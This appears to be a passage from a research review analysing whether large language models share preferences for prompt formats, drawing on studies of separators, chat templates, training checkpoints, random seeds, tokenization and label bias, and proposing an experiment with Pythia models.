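Noise hides less of the agreement between models when some prompts are far better than others. Cheng and colleagues' results on three datasets are consistent with this. The best candidate prompt beats the average by 10.7 points on Google-RE, 9.4 on T-REX and 7.0 on Levy/Holt, and the transfer scores fall in the same order. But three datasets are too few to establish a trend, especially as Levy/Holt is a different kind of task from the other two.

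Su and colleagues' results provide a better test, since the same separators had large effects on some benchmarks and small ones on others. For the two Llama models:

| | Spread, 8B | Spread, 70B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 29.1 | 40.0 | 0.44 |
| MMLU | 18.3 | 16.1 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.8 | 2.6 | 0.48 |

Agreement was no higher where the differences between formats were larger. Because both models answered the same questions, chance in which questions were included may have slightly raised the correlation on ARC-Challenge, which has far fewer questions than MMLU. Still, large differences seem to make a model's ranking of formats more reliable without making it more similar to another model's.

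Cheng and colleagues' candidates also differ in meaning. Some ask for the wrong fact, and these should fail with every model. They probably account for some of the high agreement the study found, but nobody has measured how much. One could do so by removing them and counting the matches again.

### Averaging over tasks

Sorensen and colleagues average over eight datasets, so a modest but consistent advantage shows up in almost every pair of models. By the calculation above, a correlation of 0.35 would be enough to produce their result. The same correlation could easily fail to show up in a strict count on a single dataset.

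Averaging over tasks doesn't make the models' rankings more alike. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, and the separator rankings on it are almost free of noise, yet the mean correlation between models is only 0.28.

### Similar models

Most of the models in the studies that find shared preferences are related. Perez and colleagues used only the GPT series, and Cheng and colleagues relied heavily on Llama and its descendants. Perez and colleagues also found that prompts carried over best between models of similar size, as one would expect if similarity between models mattered.

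*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) offers some support for this. It measured how much individual adjectives in a prompt changed the output of several models. Rankings of the adjectives were nearly uncorrelated between most models. The correlation was 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B, and −0.04 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. The one clear exception was o3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, with a correlation of 0.44. The study ranks adjectives by their impact on the output, not by whether they make answers more accurate.

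In the separator results, however, Llama 70B correlates more strongly with Gemma 2 9B (0.68), which differs in both developer and size, than with Llama 8B (0.37). Family also matters little in Cheng and colleagues' results, where LLaMA-2-13B shared its best question with the smaller LLaMA-2 model on 33 of 41 relations and with GPT-3.5 on 31. Voronov and colleagues also found low overlap within families. Similarity between models may increase agreement in some cases, but it doesn't explain why one group of studies finds agreement and the other doesn't.

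### Natural wording

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Voronov and colleagues to the prompts. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary questions, which resemble the text that all models learn from, while Voronov and colleagues used rigid templates. If this explanation is right, models should share preferences for natural wording even if their preferences for colons and line breaks differ.

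Other studies of natural wording don't support this. Cao and colleagues paraphrased ordinary requests and found an average correlation between models of only 0.11, though noise probably lowered it. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models estimated scores with 58 differently worded prompts. Almost every pair of models correlated only weakly in which prompts gave the most accurate estimates. And the exclamation mark, a very unnatural separator, was the best or second-best option for four models from three developers.

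## Tuned models, successive versions and training checkpoints

Most of the models compared so far differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why different formats work best for them. The cause is easier to isolate in models with a common origin, especially two training runs of the same recipe, which may differ only in their random seed.

### Successive GPT versions

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, put the same content into plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. YAML, like JSON, is a notation for structured data. They tested two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 versions both date from June 2023 and differ in how much text they can take in. The GPT-4 versions date from June and November 2023. The table gives each model's best format, then its worst:

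| Test | GPT-3.5, both versions | GPT-4, June | GPT-4, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | JSON / Markdown | Markdown / JSON | Markdown / JSON |
| Finding names in financial documents | plain text / YAML | YAML / plain text | YAML / plain text |
| Describing hidden functions (FIND) | plain text / Markdown | plain text / Markdown | Markdown / plain text |
| Writing Python code (HumanEval) | JSON / plain text | plain text / JSON | Markdown and JSON / plain text |
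| Translating Java to C# | JSON / plain text | Markdown / plain text | Markdown / plain text |
| Translating C# to Java | JSON / plain text | JSON / plain text | JSON / plain text |
| Translating Java to Python | Markdown / plain text | JSON / plain text | JSON / plain text |

The table leaves out two ties. YAML was tied for worst format on HumanEval for one GPT-3.5 version, and JSON was tied for best format on Java to C# for one GPT-4 version.

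He and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 prefers JSON and GPT-4 prefers Markdown. This is true on MMLU, but the preferences are reversed on the Java-to-Python task. Even on MMLU, GPT-4's results are better evidence against JSON than for Markdown. Markdown beats the next-best format by only 0.2 points, while JSON trails the third-best by 2.8 points for the June version and 6.8 for the November version.

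Changing the model version reversed format preferences on some tasks and left them unchanged on others. The two GPT-4 versions have the same best format on five of the seven tests, where chance would give about two. The order of all four formats for GPT-3.5 is the exact reverse of the order for the November GPT-4 on three tests, which should happen by chance on only one test in 24. On C# to Java, however, the formats rank in the same order for all four models. Plain text is the worst format for every model on all three translation tests, 4 to 12 points below the next-worst.

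The paper also measures the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) between models' top formats, counting every format that is statistically indistinguishable from a model's best. The IoU was often below 0.2 between the two series and above 0.7 between the GPT-3.5 versions. With only four formats, the smallest nonzero IoU is 0.25, so a value below 0.2 on a single test must be 0. If each model had one clear favourite, two unrelated models would have an IoU of 0 three times out of four, so these low values are weak evidence that the series disagree, and the exact reversals are better evidence.

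The high overlap between the two GPT-3.5 versions is no more informative. Their scores on the translation tests differ by less than 0.1 points, so they are probably almost the same model. The overlap shows that the rankings are repeatable on the same questions, but not that preferences persist after an update.

He et al. also measured how often a model gave the same answer under two formats. GPT-3.5 gave identical answers to only 16% of MMLU questions when the prompts were in Markdown and JSON. But its accuracies with these formats were 50% and 60%, so even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, both would be correct on about 30% of questions. The 16% is therefore probably low partly because the model worded the same answer differently. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 were above 50%.

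According to the abstract, GPT-3.5's performance varied by up to 40% on a code translation task. In the full results, however, its largest range in translation is 18%, from 66.5 to 78.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference answer.

Some of the differences have causes other than layout. The June GPT-4 scored 76% on HumanEval with plain text and 22% with JSON, because with JSON it usually wrote out its reasoning and stopped before producing any code. The November version didn't do this. In the test on financial documents, the JSON prompt contains a sample answer that is missing from the prompt in at least one other format.

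All four models are now old. *PromptResponse* (2026) comes closest to repeating the seven tests, but it covers only one of them, rewriting the HumanEval problems in JSON, Markdown and YAML. *The Format Tax* (2026) tests ten models from 2024 and 2025 with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, but it varies the format of the model's reply rather than the format of the prompt.

Some evidence comes from people who moved prompts to newer versions. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a switch from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview, which both needed more structured and explicit prompts. The format of the examples (plain text, JSON or XML) also mattered. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three developers on 218 Python tasks. Solved examples helped the newer GPT model little or not at all, but still helped the newer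 Qwen model a lot. Both papers sensibly advise testing prompts again after an update, but neither isolates the effect of layout.

### How tuning could replace a base model's preferences

Developers usually format instruction-tuning requests and replies with a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each message. Later stages may train the model on comparisons between replies or on rewards for correct answers.

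Instruction tuning could change a model's format ranking in two ways. The model may improve particularly with the layouts used in the tuning data. It also learns what form an answer should take. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) suggests that this second effect may account for most of the gain from instruction tuning, especially when there is little tuning data. If a base model does badly with a format because it rarely gives a permitted answer, tuning could raise that format's rank without making the model better at the task.

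*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) includes a small before-and-after comparison on MMLU. Besides the standard version with lettered options, it has two versions with other symbols in place of the letters. In the cloze version, the model sees no list of options, and the answer with the most probable text counts as its choice. The hybrid version shows the options but also scores their text. Accuracies are in percent:

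| Version of MMLU | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| Other symbols, first set | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| Other symbols, second set | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| Cloze | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| Hybrid | 37.8 | 37.7 |

Tuning raised the scores with unfamiliar symbols by about 14 points and barely changed the cloze and hybrid scores. The base model does better with cloze than with either set of symbols, but as a result of this change, the chat model does worse with cloze than with either set. The two models order six of the ten pairs of formats the same way, close to the 61% that Sclar and colleagues found for Falcon-7B and its tuned version.

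However, all four reversals are between a version that scores symbols and one that scores text. The three versions that differ only in their symbols rank in the same order before and after tuning. This comparison shows that tuning can change which scoring method suits a model, but gives no sign that it reordered the layouts within one method.

Chat templates complicate such comparisons because a base model has usually never seen one. Using a template can help or hurt. It lowered accuracy for all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), where models assessed job applicants, the template raised the share of valid replies from 62% to 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29% to 58% for Gemma 2 2B. The share of decisions that changed with the résumé's presentation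 fell from 36% to 30% for Llama but rose from 36% to 46% for Gemma.

A fair before-and-after test would therefore run the tuned model both with and without its template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which tries to detect from models' outputs whether the models are related, omits the template for the same reason. Omitting it made detection 1% to 3% more accurate, but that gain is smaller than the variation in the paper's results.

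If tuning changes which prompt formats a model prefers, most of the change may come early. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four publicly released training stages of OLMo 2 7B. The base model failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases. After training on example replies, it failed in 58, and after the two later stages, in 49 and 48. The test measured recall rather than format rankings, but the results suggest looking for the largest change in preferences between the base model and the first tuned version.

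### Checkpoints from one training run

No published study seems to have tracked how a ranking of many formats changes across the checkpoints of one training run. The closest evidence covers only two formats, lettered and cloze, which also differ in how the answer is scored. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, defines both because each has limitations. For example, cloze can't handle an option like "none of the above".

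Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a 13B model from scratch and tested it on MMLU during training. It did better with cloze until around 800 billion tokens, when its accuracy with letters jumped, and from then on it did better with letters. A preference measured early in a training run can therefore be the opposite of the final one, even though the recipe hasn't changed. The finished Llama 3 70B also does better with letters, scoring 78.7% compared with 60.6% with cloze.

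For a given benchmark, most fully trained models do better with the same one of these two formats. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight benchmarks. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. The direction was the same for nearly all models. A question such as "Which of the following…?" often makes little sense without its options, so agreement here is less surprising than agreement about punctuation such as colons would be.

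Lee and colleagues go further and argue that models share preferences for individual questions. They trained a classifier to choose between the letter format and the cloze format for each question. On most benchmarks, it worked nearly as well when its training labels came from a vote among three models instead of the model under test. But they list the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could learn to choose the letter format whenever a model's habitual letter is correct. This would explain why Qwen3 0.6B gained 28 points on WinoGrande, a test with two options, and overtook the much larger Qwen3 8B. This problem doesn't affect the average results for each benchmark.

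For smaller changes to a prompt, the only evidence is indirect and comes from an older kind of model. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) measured gender bias in checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. Late checkpoints agreed closely overall, but the results for individual templates kept fluctuating. If accuracy fluctuates in the same way, a format ranking from a single checkpoint would depend partly on when in training that checkpoint was saved.

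### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices in a training run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its data. Training a model twice and changing only the seed produces two models with the same data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture. If the two models rank formats differently by more than measurement error can explain, the difference must come from those random choices. Comparing models from different developers can't show this, because they differ in many other ways.

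If the models agree, on the other hand, the preference follows from the recipe. That leaves open which part of the recipe is responsible.

Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models that differed only in their initial weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the lettered format and 37.5% in the cloze format. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.5 and 0.1 points, so every model must have done better with cloze. But guessing would give 25%. The models all did better with cloze because none of them could yet answer lettered questions, so the result is little evidence of whether they would share a preference between two formats they could all use.

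van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released the best public material for a finer test. Pythia is a family of open models with published data and checkpoints. The new release brings the total to ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Accuracy is mostly similar across seeds, but the individual answers differ. Agreement with the original run settles at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All these answers come from the same prompts, so they don't show whether the seeds rank formats alike. Two runs could get different questions right and still lose the same amount of accuracy when a colon disappears.

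Other measures also vary with the seed. In the RoBERTa experiments, bias scores for individual professions correlated at about 0.60 between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that prompts meant to get around a model's safety training have more similar effects on models tuned from one pretraining run than on models from separate runs, even if the second run reuses the first one's seed. Format preferences may well differ between runs too, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

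### An experiment that would settle it

The ten 410M Pythia models are a good place to start. Two of them had sudden jumps in training loss and unusual accuracy, so the analysis should report results with and without them. The 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained would be more realistic, but they are not public, according to van der Wal and colleagues.

Each model would answer the same questions in 50 formats from Sclar and colleagues' grammar, with the same solved examples. The formats should vary labels, separators and spacing. Scoring should use the text of the answers, because we can't expect models this small to handle lettered options. Suitable tests include ARC-Easy, PIQA and SciQ, on which all five sizes beat guessing. ARC-Easy has 2,376 test questions, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is 1.0 point. If the formats' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points,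 the reliability of the measured accuracies would be about 0.79, and higher if some of the error cancels between formats.

The analysis would compare the models on separate halves of the questions and correct for noise. A second set of models with a different recipe but similar abilities would complete the comparison. The possible explanations predict different corrected correlations:

| | Two seeds, same recipe | Two models, different recipes |
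|---|---|---|
| A cause common to all models | near 1 | near 1 |
| A cause specific to each recipe | near 1 | near 0 |
| Accidents of training | near 0 | near 0 |

The true values will probably lie in between. A correlation of 0.6 between seeds and 0.2 between recipes would mean that all three contribute. Repeating the calculation for the ten worst formats would show whether the same formats do badly across seeds even when results for the other formats differ.

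Checkpoints could then show when the runs diverge. If preferences are accidents of each run, the runs should settle on different rankings, whereas if the training recipe determines them, the runs should move towards the same ranking. In both cases, late checkpoints should closely match their own run's final model, so a single run can't distinguish between the two explanations, however many checkpoints it has.

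Changing the seed in PolyPythias changes both the initial weights and how documents are combined into training batches. Separating their effects would require additional runs that change only one of the two.

The OLMo models are better suited to studying tuning. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 18 public checkpoints of the OLMo 2 7B base model and seven of its instruction-tuned version. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists several tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B built from one base model. Some were trained on example replies, while others went straight to learning from rewards. If the example replies, rather than the rewards, replace the base model's preferences, the first group's format rankings should differ much more from the base model's than the second group's do.

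Tuning also has a random element. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models and found that the strength of a bias varied between tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. Averaging over three seeds gave a clearer pattern. A study of format preferences would also need several tuning runs from each base model, because a change seen in a single run could be due to the seed rather than a consistent effect of tuning.

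## What could make models agree or differ

A change in a prompt's layout can affect the answer at several steps. The tokenizer splits the characters into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The model's layers then pass information between positions through a mechanism called attention, and the resulting vector at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token. Some effects of layout should be similar in all models, while others depend on details that vary between models.

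### Tokenization

Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, mention that Llama-2-7B splits the word "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B has a single token for it. Separators can differ in the same way, even between generations of one family:

| Text after a label | Llama 2 tokens | Llama 3 tokens |
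|---|---|---|
| Colon, space, "The" | `:` and ` The` | `:` and ` The` |
| Colon, line break | `:` and `\n` | `:\n` |
| Colon, two line breaks | `:`, `\n` and `\n` | `:\n\n` |

The same edit to a prompt can change the inputs to two models' first layers in different ways. If a line break replaces the space after a colon, Llama 2 still gets its usual colon token, followed by a token for the line break. Llama 3 instead gets a single token for the colon and line break, with its own vector learned from text where a colon ends a line.

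Existing results give little sign that models with the same tokenizer agree more about formats, as they should if tokenization mattered a lot. In the separator experiment by Su and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's ranking was closer to that of Gemma 2 9B, which has a different tokenizer, than to that of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same one. LLaMA-2-7B also agreed with LLaMA-2-13B, which shares its tokenizer, hardly more often than with Falcon-7B, which doesn't.

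These pairs differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of tokenization. A cleaner test would give one model the same characters tokenized in two different ways. Llama 3 also has separate tokens for the colon and the line break, so a researcher could enter those two instead of the combined token. No published study seems to have done this for separators. If Llama 3 did worse with the separate tokens, the reason might just be that this split is rare in its training data.

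### Familiarity

A model may better process a prompt that resembles text from its training. Web pages and exam papers contain many lines that begin "Question:", and few that begin "QUESTION ::". An unusual layout may make it harder for the model to recognise that a question is coming and that an answer should follow.

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *n* tokens in a prompt, given the tokens before it, then

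perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of ln *p*ᵢ).

If a model assigns the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the prompt has a perplexity of about 2.8. On average, its tokens are as hard to predict as a pick from 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues found that prompts with lower perplexity performed better over a wide range of tasks. They started with a few handwritten prompts and produced more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into another language and back. But *The language of prompting* (2023), which varied the linguistic structure of prompts, found no apparent correlation between perplexity and performance. Cao and colleagues later calculated the correlation separately for each of their requests and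 found no clear relationship either. However, each of their correlations covers only 11 wordings with noisy scores, and with so few points, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.3 either way.

All three studies changed the wording, so none tests whether familiar formats work better. Perplexity is also not very sensitive to format. If ten of a prompt's 200 tokens belong to the layout, and an odd layout makes each of those ten tokens ten times less likely, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises by only 12%. A longer separator could even lower it if the extra tokens are easy to predict. Better measures would be the perplexity of the layout tokens alone, or something like Min-K% Prob, which Cao and colleagues also calculated. Min-K% Prob averages the log-likelihood of only the least likely tokens in a prompt.

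If familiarity with a format affects accuracy, models should agree to some extent, because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Suppose that the same formats are familiar to all models, that familiarity correlates with accuracy at *r* in each model, and that the models have nothing else in common. Two models' accuracies will then correlate at *r*². An *r* of 0.53 would produce the average correlation of 0.28 between Su and colleagues' four open models, while an *r* of 0.3 would produce a correlation of only 0.09. Models could therefore share a preference for familiar formats and still agree only weakly, as long as familiarity is one influence among several.

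A character's frequency doesn't explain the separator results well. Commas are far more common in ordinary text than exclamation marks, but on MMLU the exclamation mark beat the comma by 7 to 15 points for all four open models. Su and colleagues also counted five characters in Tulu, a public dataset for instruction tuning. The line break made up 67% of the total, each of the two angle brackets about 8%, and the semicolon less than 1%. Yet the semicolon beat both angle brackets for Gemma and Llama 70B, though it lost to both for Qwen and Llama 8B. None of these models is known to have trained on Tulu, so its counts may not match their training data.

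Su and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the Tulu data, after which the line break was the best separator on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and tied for best on ARC-Challenge. We would expect this if models prefer familiar formats, but the line break led by less than one point each time, and the model may have done best with it before the training too. In a second version, they replaced the line breaks in the chat template with random characters. The line break still came first on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so changing the template wasn't enough to remove the preference. The spread over all 30 separators on MMLU was 1.2 points after the ordinary training and 2.2 after the random version, compared with 16 to 29 for the four larger open models.

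Tuning can also make models respond differently to the same format. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) tested prompts that contained the correct answer, such as "The answer is 0." Two sizes of Flan-T5, a model that Google tuned on a large set of tasks, failed on these prompts, while GPT-3.5, GPT-JT and two Llama 2 chat models did not. The larger Flan-T5 often wrote the answer in words instead of giving its number, but this problem went away when the prompt listed the numbered options or explained the numbers in an instruction. The failures are partly due to strict answer parsing, but they show how one developer's tuning data can make a model fail with a format that works for other models.

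Solved examples should make prior familiarity with a layout matter less, since a model can predict how the layout continues after reading it once or twice. This fits the 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, in which one solved example made models much less sensitive to small changes in a template and further examples had a smaller effect.

### Attention to the right example

A separator marks where one example ends and the next begins. If the model misses the boundary, it may combine the question from one example with the answer from another. Such a mistake would occur in attention, because attention determines which earlier tokens influence the next one.

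Su and colleagues studied this with a dictionary-lookup task, in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for a given key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then measured how strongly the correct key influenced the output relative to the other keys, and this score was 25% higher with a line break as the separator than with a space. A paired t-test gave a t-statistic of 15.59, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

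The paper calls these attention scores, but they were calculated by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and records how much the output changes. This measures a token's influence on the answer by any route, not the model's attention weights. The result is also less surprising under this method, because a model that returns the correct value must be using the correct key, so removing that key should change its output more. The higher score could therefore be another sign that the model does better with line breaks, rather than an explanation of why.

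Su and colleagues made these measurements only on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can't show whether the same separators direct attention well in other models. In the closest comparison, the researchers had models sort banking queries into 77 types and replaced the meaningful labels with names such as "class_00". Both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B depended heavily on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and Llama's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80%.

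All models need to find the boundaries between examples, which is a reason to expect agreement about very clear or very confusing separators. If confusion about boundaries is also the main reason that models disagree, telling them what the separator is should bring their rankings closer together. Su and colleagues' test with an added line that names the separator allows us to check this on MMLU:

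| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Spread, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Spread, Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Correlation, Llama 8B and Qwen | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Correlation, Llama 8B and 70B | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Correlation, Qwen and Llama 70B | −0.01 | −0.09 |

The line raised average accuracy for all three models, but it left the correlations almost unchanged. It also hardly reduced the spread for the two Llama models. Either the models still had trouble with the boundaries after reading the line, or most of the disagreement comes from something else.

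Lu and colleagues found that instructions and field labels had higher average saliency scores than the text of the question in four models, which may help explain why layout has so much influence. These gradient-based scores estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in each token's vector. However, the experiment varied the text of the questions and not the format, so it doesn't show that the models respond to the same layouts.

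### Label bias

A model may be biased towards one answer label regardless of the question, and the prompt format can change how strong that bias is. For example, if "Answer:" makes "Positive" more likely than "Negative" even with no review in the prompt, the model will label borderline reviews as positive.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three sources of bias in how GPT-3 chose labels. It favoured labels that were frequent in the solved examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words common in ordinary text. After three positive reviews and one negative one, in that order, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On DBPedia, where all 14 labels are equally common, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a label's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it.

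To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". With one particular pair of solved examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

corrected score = probability for the question / probability for the empty input.

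Suppose GPT-3 gives a new review a 55% probability of being positive:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Corrected score | 0.89 | 1.18 |

The correction changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative", because the model gives "Positive" a lower probability with this review than with no review at all. The answer is now "Positive" only if the probability of "Positive" is above 0.618. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the bias over three empty inputs. For another sentiment prompt, they found that GPT-3 would reach 94% accuracy if the threshold were 0.68 instead of 0.5. GPT-3 could already tell the reviews apart, but the bias made it mislabel many of them.

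If label bias causes format effects, the correction should make formats perform more alike. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 15 formats for sentiment classification. Average and worst-case accuracy rose, and the variation between formats fell. They also tested 15 formats for each of three kinds of factual question. Average and worst-case accuracy rose again, but they claim less variation only for the sentiment task. The sentiment formats also differ in wording and label names, so they don't test layout alone.

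Label bias may also explain some of the extreme results that Sclar and colleagues report. A model that gives the same answer to every question has an accuracy equal to the share of questions with that answer. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-70B both fell to about 0.04 on task280, the task about stereotypes, and to between 0.07 and 0.08 on task317. Such similar low scores would be a strange coincidence unless both models had defaulted to the same rare label in each task. However, the formats that led to these scores were different for the two models. Counting how often each model chose each label would show whether this happened.

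Giving the same answer every time can't explain every collapse. On task214, which has two options, LLaMA-2-70B scored 0.92 with its best format and 0.04 with its worst. If each option is correct about half the time, a constant answer would score about 0.5. To score 0.04, the model must pick the wrong option almost every time, as if the format had made it answer the opposite question.

Whether label bias makes models agree about formats depends on the bias each model starts with. Bias can be measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability a model gives to "Positive", so a model that favours neither label has a bias of 0. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and model A starts with a bias of +0.5 and model B with −0.5. A format that adds 0.5 to both raises A's bias to +1.0 and removes B's, so it lowers A's accuracy and raises B's. Models with similar starting biases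 would agree instead. Common words are likely to be much the same for all models, so some of the starting bias should be shared.

Label bias could also explain why Voronov and colleagues found that calibration often changes a model's ten best templates, if it had helped determine the original ranking. The next step is to calibrate every format for several models and check whether their rankings then agree more. If they do, differences in bias were hiding a shared preference. If they agree less, a shared bias caused some of the original agreement.

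### Combinations of features

So far, each cause could work through a single feature, such as the colon. In Sclar and colleagues' test of 500 formats on LLaMA-2-7B, few features had a strong effect by themselves. By a more lenient standard, two values of a feature, such as a colon and a hyphen, differ if the middle halves of their accuracy distributions don't overlap:

| Feature | Tasks with a difference |
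|---|---|
| Numbering style of the options | 45% |
| Separator after the label | 43% |
| String between fields | 29% |
| Casing of the label | 3% |
| Wrapper around option numbers | 0% |
| Space before option numbers | 0% |

Even the best predictors fail on more than half the tasks. A feature that matters on one task can have the opposite effect on another. Under option ranking, the space after a double colon helped a lot on task317 but lowered accuracy from 0.616 to 0.418 on task904.

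An invented example shows how features can matter a lot in combination and not at all on their own:

| | Line break between fields | Comma between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Colon after the label | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hyphen after the label | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Formats with a colon average 0.65, as do those with a hyphen, a line break or a comma. None of the four is better than its alternative, but the bad combinations score 30 points lower than the good ones. A second model could have the same averages with the good and bad combinations swapped, which would reverse the ranking.

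Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly from one format to the next. They built chains of three formats, changing one feature at each step, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. With 300 chains on each of 24 tasks, this happened 32.4% of the time for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. If the three accuracies were unrelated, the rate would be 33.3%, because two of their six possible orders rise twice or fall twice.

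The features seem to interact more than the comparison with unrelated accuracies suggests. If each feature had its own fixed effect and the two steps changed different features, the second step would be equally likely to continue the trend or reverse it, so about half the chains would rise or fall steadily. Only a third did, which suggests that the effect of a change depends heavily on the rest of the format. But test noise also pushes the figure towards a third, and these accuracies come from only 250 questions, scored by exact prefix matching. Since most single changes have small effects, noise could account for part of the gap between a half and a third.

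### A clear signal with an unpredictable effect

A format's effect is hard to predict, even though the format is easy to identify from the model's internal state. Sclar and colleagues recorded LLaMA-2-7B's last hidden layer just before it produced its first token, for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats. They reduced each vector from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a classifier to identify the format. On new questions, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on each of the 31 tasks.

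This can happen because the classifier and the answer depend on different parts of the vector. Suppose the last layer had only two numbers. The model answers "A" if the first is positive and "B" if it is negative, and the second doesn't affect the answer. A format that adds 5 to the second number is very easy to identify but changes no answers. Another format subtracts 0.5 from the first number, a shift ten times smaller, and this turns every "A" with a value below 0.5 into a "B". To predict the effect on accuracy, we would need to know the direction of the shift and how many questions are that close to the boundary.

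The classifier's task was also fairly easy, because it had to choose between only ten formats, and some of them end in different characters, which leave a direct trace at the last position. When Sclar and colleagues repeated the classification using only the two most important dimensions, its accuracy correlated with the spread at 0.42 with one solved example and 0.56 with five. So the spread seems to tend to be larger on tasks where the shift is larger and the formats are easier to tell apart, but this doesn't show which format is better. The study measured only one model, and another could separate the same formats just as clearly but shift its answers in different directions.

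### Simple and complex interactions

Qin and colleagues looked at combinations of another kind. They kept the question fixed, made small changes to the template, and measured how this affected the way words in the question and its options work together. Their measure of an interaction is the effect that a set of words has on the answer beyond the effects of its parts. For two words,

interaction = *v*(both words) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

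where *v* is the log-odds of the correct answer when a mask symbol hides the other words.

In one example, a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs when the template used "Answers:" but chose chickens when it used "ANSWERS:". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model still connected laying with eggs, but it no longer took the "not" into account in the same way.

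The study tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed in details such as casing and separators. When a new template changed the answer, about half of the important interactions between words reversed direction, and only 3% to 7% stayed roughly the same. Even when the answer didn't change, most interactions were unstable. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words were the least stable, and those involving up to a third were the most stable.

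Instruction tuning, larger size and solved examples all made models less sensitive to format, mainly by making the low-order interactions even more stable. The high-order ones stayed about as unstable as before. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, were more sensitive than ordinary models. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the template can send the same question to different sub-networks. If so, format effects would depend on routing rules that each model learns on its own, but the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

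High-order interactions may be unstable partly because of how they are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four values of *v*, and one between eight words combines 256. If a new template shifts each value independently by about 0.1, the two-word interaction will change by about 0.2 and the eight-word one by about 1.6. The method has an extra step that reduces the number of important interactions, which may limit the problem. Comparing the results with those for a random shift of the same size would help test this explanation.

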